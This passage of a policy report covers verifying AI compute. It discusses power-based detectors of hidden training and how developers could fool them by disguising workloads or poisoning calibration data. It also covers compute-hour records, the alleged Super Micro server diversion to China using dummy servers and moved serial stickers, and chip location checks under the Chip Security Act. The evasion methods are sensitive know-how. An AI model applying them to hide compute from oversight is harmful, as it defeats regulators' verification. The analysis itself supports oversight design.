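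An earlier 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chip's own software and reached about 98% accuracy, but it detected the hardest disguise only 43% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp see a more basic weakness in that method, because the developer controls the software and could replay readings from innocent work while the chip does something else.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a program that learned the power pattern of the work the developer had declared, rather than that of training, and raised an alarm at anything else. In a test on one H200 chip, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour, so the false alarm rate on a busy chip is uncertain.

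This method fails if the developer can corrupt the recordings of declared work. Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, and the program then missed every sample of the best-hidden training run. The program gave no sign of a fault and still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the first recordings and test the alarm with training that closely resembles the permitted work.

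An alarm doesn't prove a violation either, because the program reacts to any undeclared work, including a scientific calculation that somebody forgot to declare. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, on a single chip. A company that serves many models would have to record all of them.

A power meter for a whole data centre would be far cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects large training runs by their rhythm of power use, as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

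The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. With that overhead, a developer that secretly used 10^25 FLOP would get a model no better than one trained openly with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. These results need confirmation in a real data centre, but they suggest that a sensor can deter hidden training even if it misses some attempts, because evading it takes much more compute.

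### Records that officials could use now

Most of these schemes assume that the party under inspection is a hostile state. A government checking a company in its own country can use simpler evidence, such as cloud invoices, which bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). Chips running at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second take about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a developer claims that its model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be 62.5 million chip-hours, but its invoices show 80 million for the same project. An official can ask what the other 17.5 million were for. The developer may have a good answer, such as failed experiments, but that answer would have to match the cloud provider's records.

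A developer with its own data centres has no cloud invoices, but it still has purchase records, electricity bills and staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors from outside Microsoft in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. A hidden run might need fewer people, but anyone who schedules the chips or pays for the power could notice that the official account doesn't match what they know.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep chip-hour records. California could require them to keep these records for five years, as they must already do with the unredacted versions of their published safety documents. The requirement would have to start well below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, for instance at 10^25, because officials most need to see the records of developers that claim to be just under the threshold.

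## Chip export controls and the inspection of data centres

Compute accounting works only if inspectors know where the chips are. The United States has the same problem enforcing its export controls, which aim to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Exporters must keep records of where the chips go, and officials sometimes visit a buyer to check that the chips are there. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York accused three people of defeating both checks with false papers and thousands of fake servers.

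### Which chips need a licence

The US Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Any chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence to go to China, as do some chips with lower scores. The H200 has the same score as the H100 but more memory. In January 2026 the department began to consider applications to export it to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them.

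In 2024 and 2025, companies could send the same chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. Whether an export needed a licence therefore depended on the destination and the final user, and the exporter usually had to take the buyer's word for both.

A sale leaves a purchase order, an invoice, shipping papers, a customs declaration and often a statement from the buyer naming the final user. Exporters must keep these records for five years, compared with the EU's minimum of six months for AI logs. Each server also has a serial number, and a Commerce Department officer can visit the buyer after delivery to check the numbers against the paperwork.

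### The servers that allegedly went to China

The charges are against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors don't name the company, but Super Micro Computer, which isn't charged, has acknowledged its link to the defendants.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers as if for itself. The manufacturer allegedly shipped them to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China without a licence. Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million worth went to China between late April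 and mid-May 2025 alone.

Prosecutors also say the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. That December, before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto dummies and their boxes. Sun then made false statements to the inspecting officer, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

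On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleged that some of the servers were for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the buyers were. Megaspeed isn't a defendant and says its business is lawful.

| Defendant | Status in December 2026 |
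|---|---|
| Liaw | Has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial |
| Chang | At large |
| Sun | Pleaded guilty in October to four conspiracy counts: breaking export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice |
| Shao | At large |

Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Sun's guilty plea establishes his own part in a conspiracy but doesn't prove the case against the others. The most serious charge, conspiring to violate the export control law, carries up to 20 years in prison.

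### The records that misled and the records that gave the scheme away

If the allegations are true, nearly every record that an export normally produces was false or misleading. The table draws partly on *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the March indictment.

| Record | What prosecutors say was wrong with it |
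|---|---|
| Purchase orders | They named Company-1 as the buyer of servers meant for customers in China |
| End-user documents | The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared them to show Company-1 as the final user |
| Data centre leases | Chang helped to produce false ones, so that Company-1 seemed to have room for the servers |
| Serial numbers | Sun and a broker put the stickers on dummies |
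| The manufacturer's audits | Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to manage access to the sites |

The manufacturer's compliance staff had suspicions. They put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases grew, but Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted.

A hold on sales to a named customer is also easy to avoid by ordering through another company. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the manufacturer stopped sales to Megaspeed around late February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers, and texted Sun that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

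That message is typical of the evidence prosecutors have described. The defendants used encrypted apps to discuss quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to deceive the compliance team. Encryption protects messages from outsiders in transit, but each participant's phone may still hold a copy. Surveillance cameras filmed the work with the hair dryer. No export rule required anyone to make the messages or the video. Payments passed through banks in New York, and the manufacturer's sales records show how much Company-1 bought.

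The official records were still useful, as Cruise's crash report was, because they contained the buyer's claim to have the real servers, which a video of somebody preparing dummy servers contradicts. Without those records, prosecutors would still have had evidence of odd behaviour in a warehouse, but less evidence of fraud.

### An earlier case that ended in a plea

Alan Hao Hsu, who owned the Texas company Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them.

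Hao Global's bank records did not match its shipping papers. Investigators traced more than $50 million in transfers from China to Hsu and the company. A seller that describes Nvidia chips as generic computer parts on a customs form still can't easily stop the bank from recording who paid for them.

In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. An inspector who relies on labels could dismiss such chips as unimportant, and could also be fooled by stickers like those that allegedly made fake servers look real in the Super Micro case.

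### How many chips reach China illegally

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) uses public reports and other indirect evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, as one would expect when smugglers try to hide their trade.

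The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to conclude in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months. The total could be higher, because this figure covers only sales for which the reporters found evidence.

Court cases provide another minimum, if the charges hold up. If a server with eight chips costs roughly $300,000, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025 contained about 13,600 chips. That is more than the lowest estimate for all of 2024, so either smuggling grew quickly or that estimate is too low. Prosecutors have also charged the owner of a California company with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

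### When everyone who signs gains from the lie

The buyer of a server, the reseller that arranged the sale and the data centre that is supposed to host it may all confirm that the server is where it should be. If each has a 10% chance of giving a false answer, independently of the others, the chance that all three do so is 0.1%. But if all three profit from the same diversion, they will tell the same lie, so the second and third confirmations add no evidence and the chance is still 10%.

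The seller can have the same interest. Super Micro's compliance team tried to stop some sales, while prosecutors say that Liaw, a co-founder, was working to complete them. In one text quoted by Inquisitr, he thanked Shao for "bringing big business".

Records are more reliable when they come from somebody who gains nothing from the diversion, such as the electricity supplier. At $300,000 each, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, and each can draw around ten kilowatts. Running them all would take about 83 megawatts, far more than a warehouse uses. A buyer can fake a lease for that much capacity, but the power company knows how much it delivered. The bill wouldn't settle the matter if the buyer said the servers were still in storage, but it would then have to explain why it was keeping billions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing chips in boxes.

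Auditors can also lose their independence, as the allegation about a friendly auditor shows. An audit isn't much of a check if the buyer or a salesman can choose the auditor. It would be safer for the Commerce Department to pick the auditor and the day of the visit.

Insiders know the most about violations, and a reward can persuade them to report what they know. A warehouse worker who has put serial numbers on dummy hardware, for example, could report the deception. The Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

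Inspectors could also do better without any new law. If nine in ten servers in a warehouse are dummies, an officer who picks two at random and switches them on has a 99% chance of finding at least one dummy. This takes a power supply and some technical skill, and the officer, not the host, must choose the servers.

### How a chip can prove where it is

A working chip can do something that no sticker can. Suppose the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and keeps a list that links the keys to serial numbers. Location verification could then work as follows:

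1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The random number prevents the chip's owner from preparing an answer in advance. The signature shows which chip replied. The delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* satisfies

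*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the limit is 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. Cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign, so the real distance is usually shorter still. (A cautious inspector would rely on the 1,500 km, since a smuggler might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre.)

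China's Hainan island is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. The method works less well close to the border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, which adds about one millisecond to the round trip, and ordinary network delays can be longer than that.

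A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply shows very little, because the network may just be busy. The main way to fake a fast reply is to extract the chip's key and put it in another machine near the landmark. Researchers have often broken the security of leading chips, so this is a real risk, but if each chip had its own key, a smuggler would have to extract every one.

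### What a silent chip means

The simplest way for a smuggler to evade a check is not to reply. Legally held chips also fail to reply when they break down or their owners switch them off. If 5% of them miss any given weekly check, a company with 10,000 chips will have 500 that don't reply each week, too many to investigate. If failures are independent, the chance that a legally held chip misses four checks in a row is 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000. Failures often aren't independent, since a power cut can stop every chip in a building from replying, but the owner can easily prove that a power cut happened.

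Storage is a bigger loophole because chips in boxes can't respond to a location check, and Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers. A location rule would need to set a deadline for each chip to go online and require an inspection if it doesn't. With a deadline of 60 days, the servers that allegedly went to China by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July, a month before the manufacturer's audit and five months before the government's inspection. The check wouldn't have stopped those shipments, but it might have limited later ones.

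### The Chip Security Act

Since 2025, Congress has been considering a bill to require location checks on chips. Under the text published by the House Rules Committee (2025), the Commerce Department would have a year to require that covered chips have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before they are exported. The bill would also require companies to report signs that chips had been diverted and the department to study further security measures, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill.

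The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro case (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July it was expected to go into the Senate's annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, an article reproduced by Senator Banks's office), though the fate of the defence bill was still uncertain.

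Nvidia has argued against compulsory controls in its chips. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, warned that such features would give hackers a way in. But in December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. This software helps honest data centres keep track of their chips, but smugglers won't install it.

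Nvidia's position also makes some questions harder for the company to answer. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in early December 2026 that Nvidia had found no evidence of Megaspeed diverting its chips, according to Inquisitr. Signed replies from the chips could have supported or contradicted that statement.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objects that location features would create new vulnerabilities in American chips, including those that allies use. Any new function can contain mistakes, but the risk depends on the design. A function that only signs a random number lets an attacker do much less than one that can switch the chip off remotely, and a location check doesn't need remote shutdown.

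The privacy objection seems weaker. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, argues that the method doesn't enable government surveillance. A 10-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is somewhere in a circle 3,000 km across, and contains nothing about the user or the work. Repeated checks from several landmarks would reveal more, and a foreign government may not want American officials to know even roughly where its computers are. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Customers with such fears may buy elsewhere.

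Who runs the landmarks would matter as much as the technology. If the exporter collects the replies and reports only what it considers suspicious, the government would again be relying on a company that profits from selling the chips. The landmarks could instead send every signed reply to the Commerce Department, which could check the signatures itself.

Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent servers in Malaysia over the internet, often lawfully, and a chip there will respond to a nearby landmark server just as quickly whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. To identify the user, an official would need the data centre's customer records, which are reliable only if the data centre checks its customers' identities carefully.
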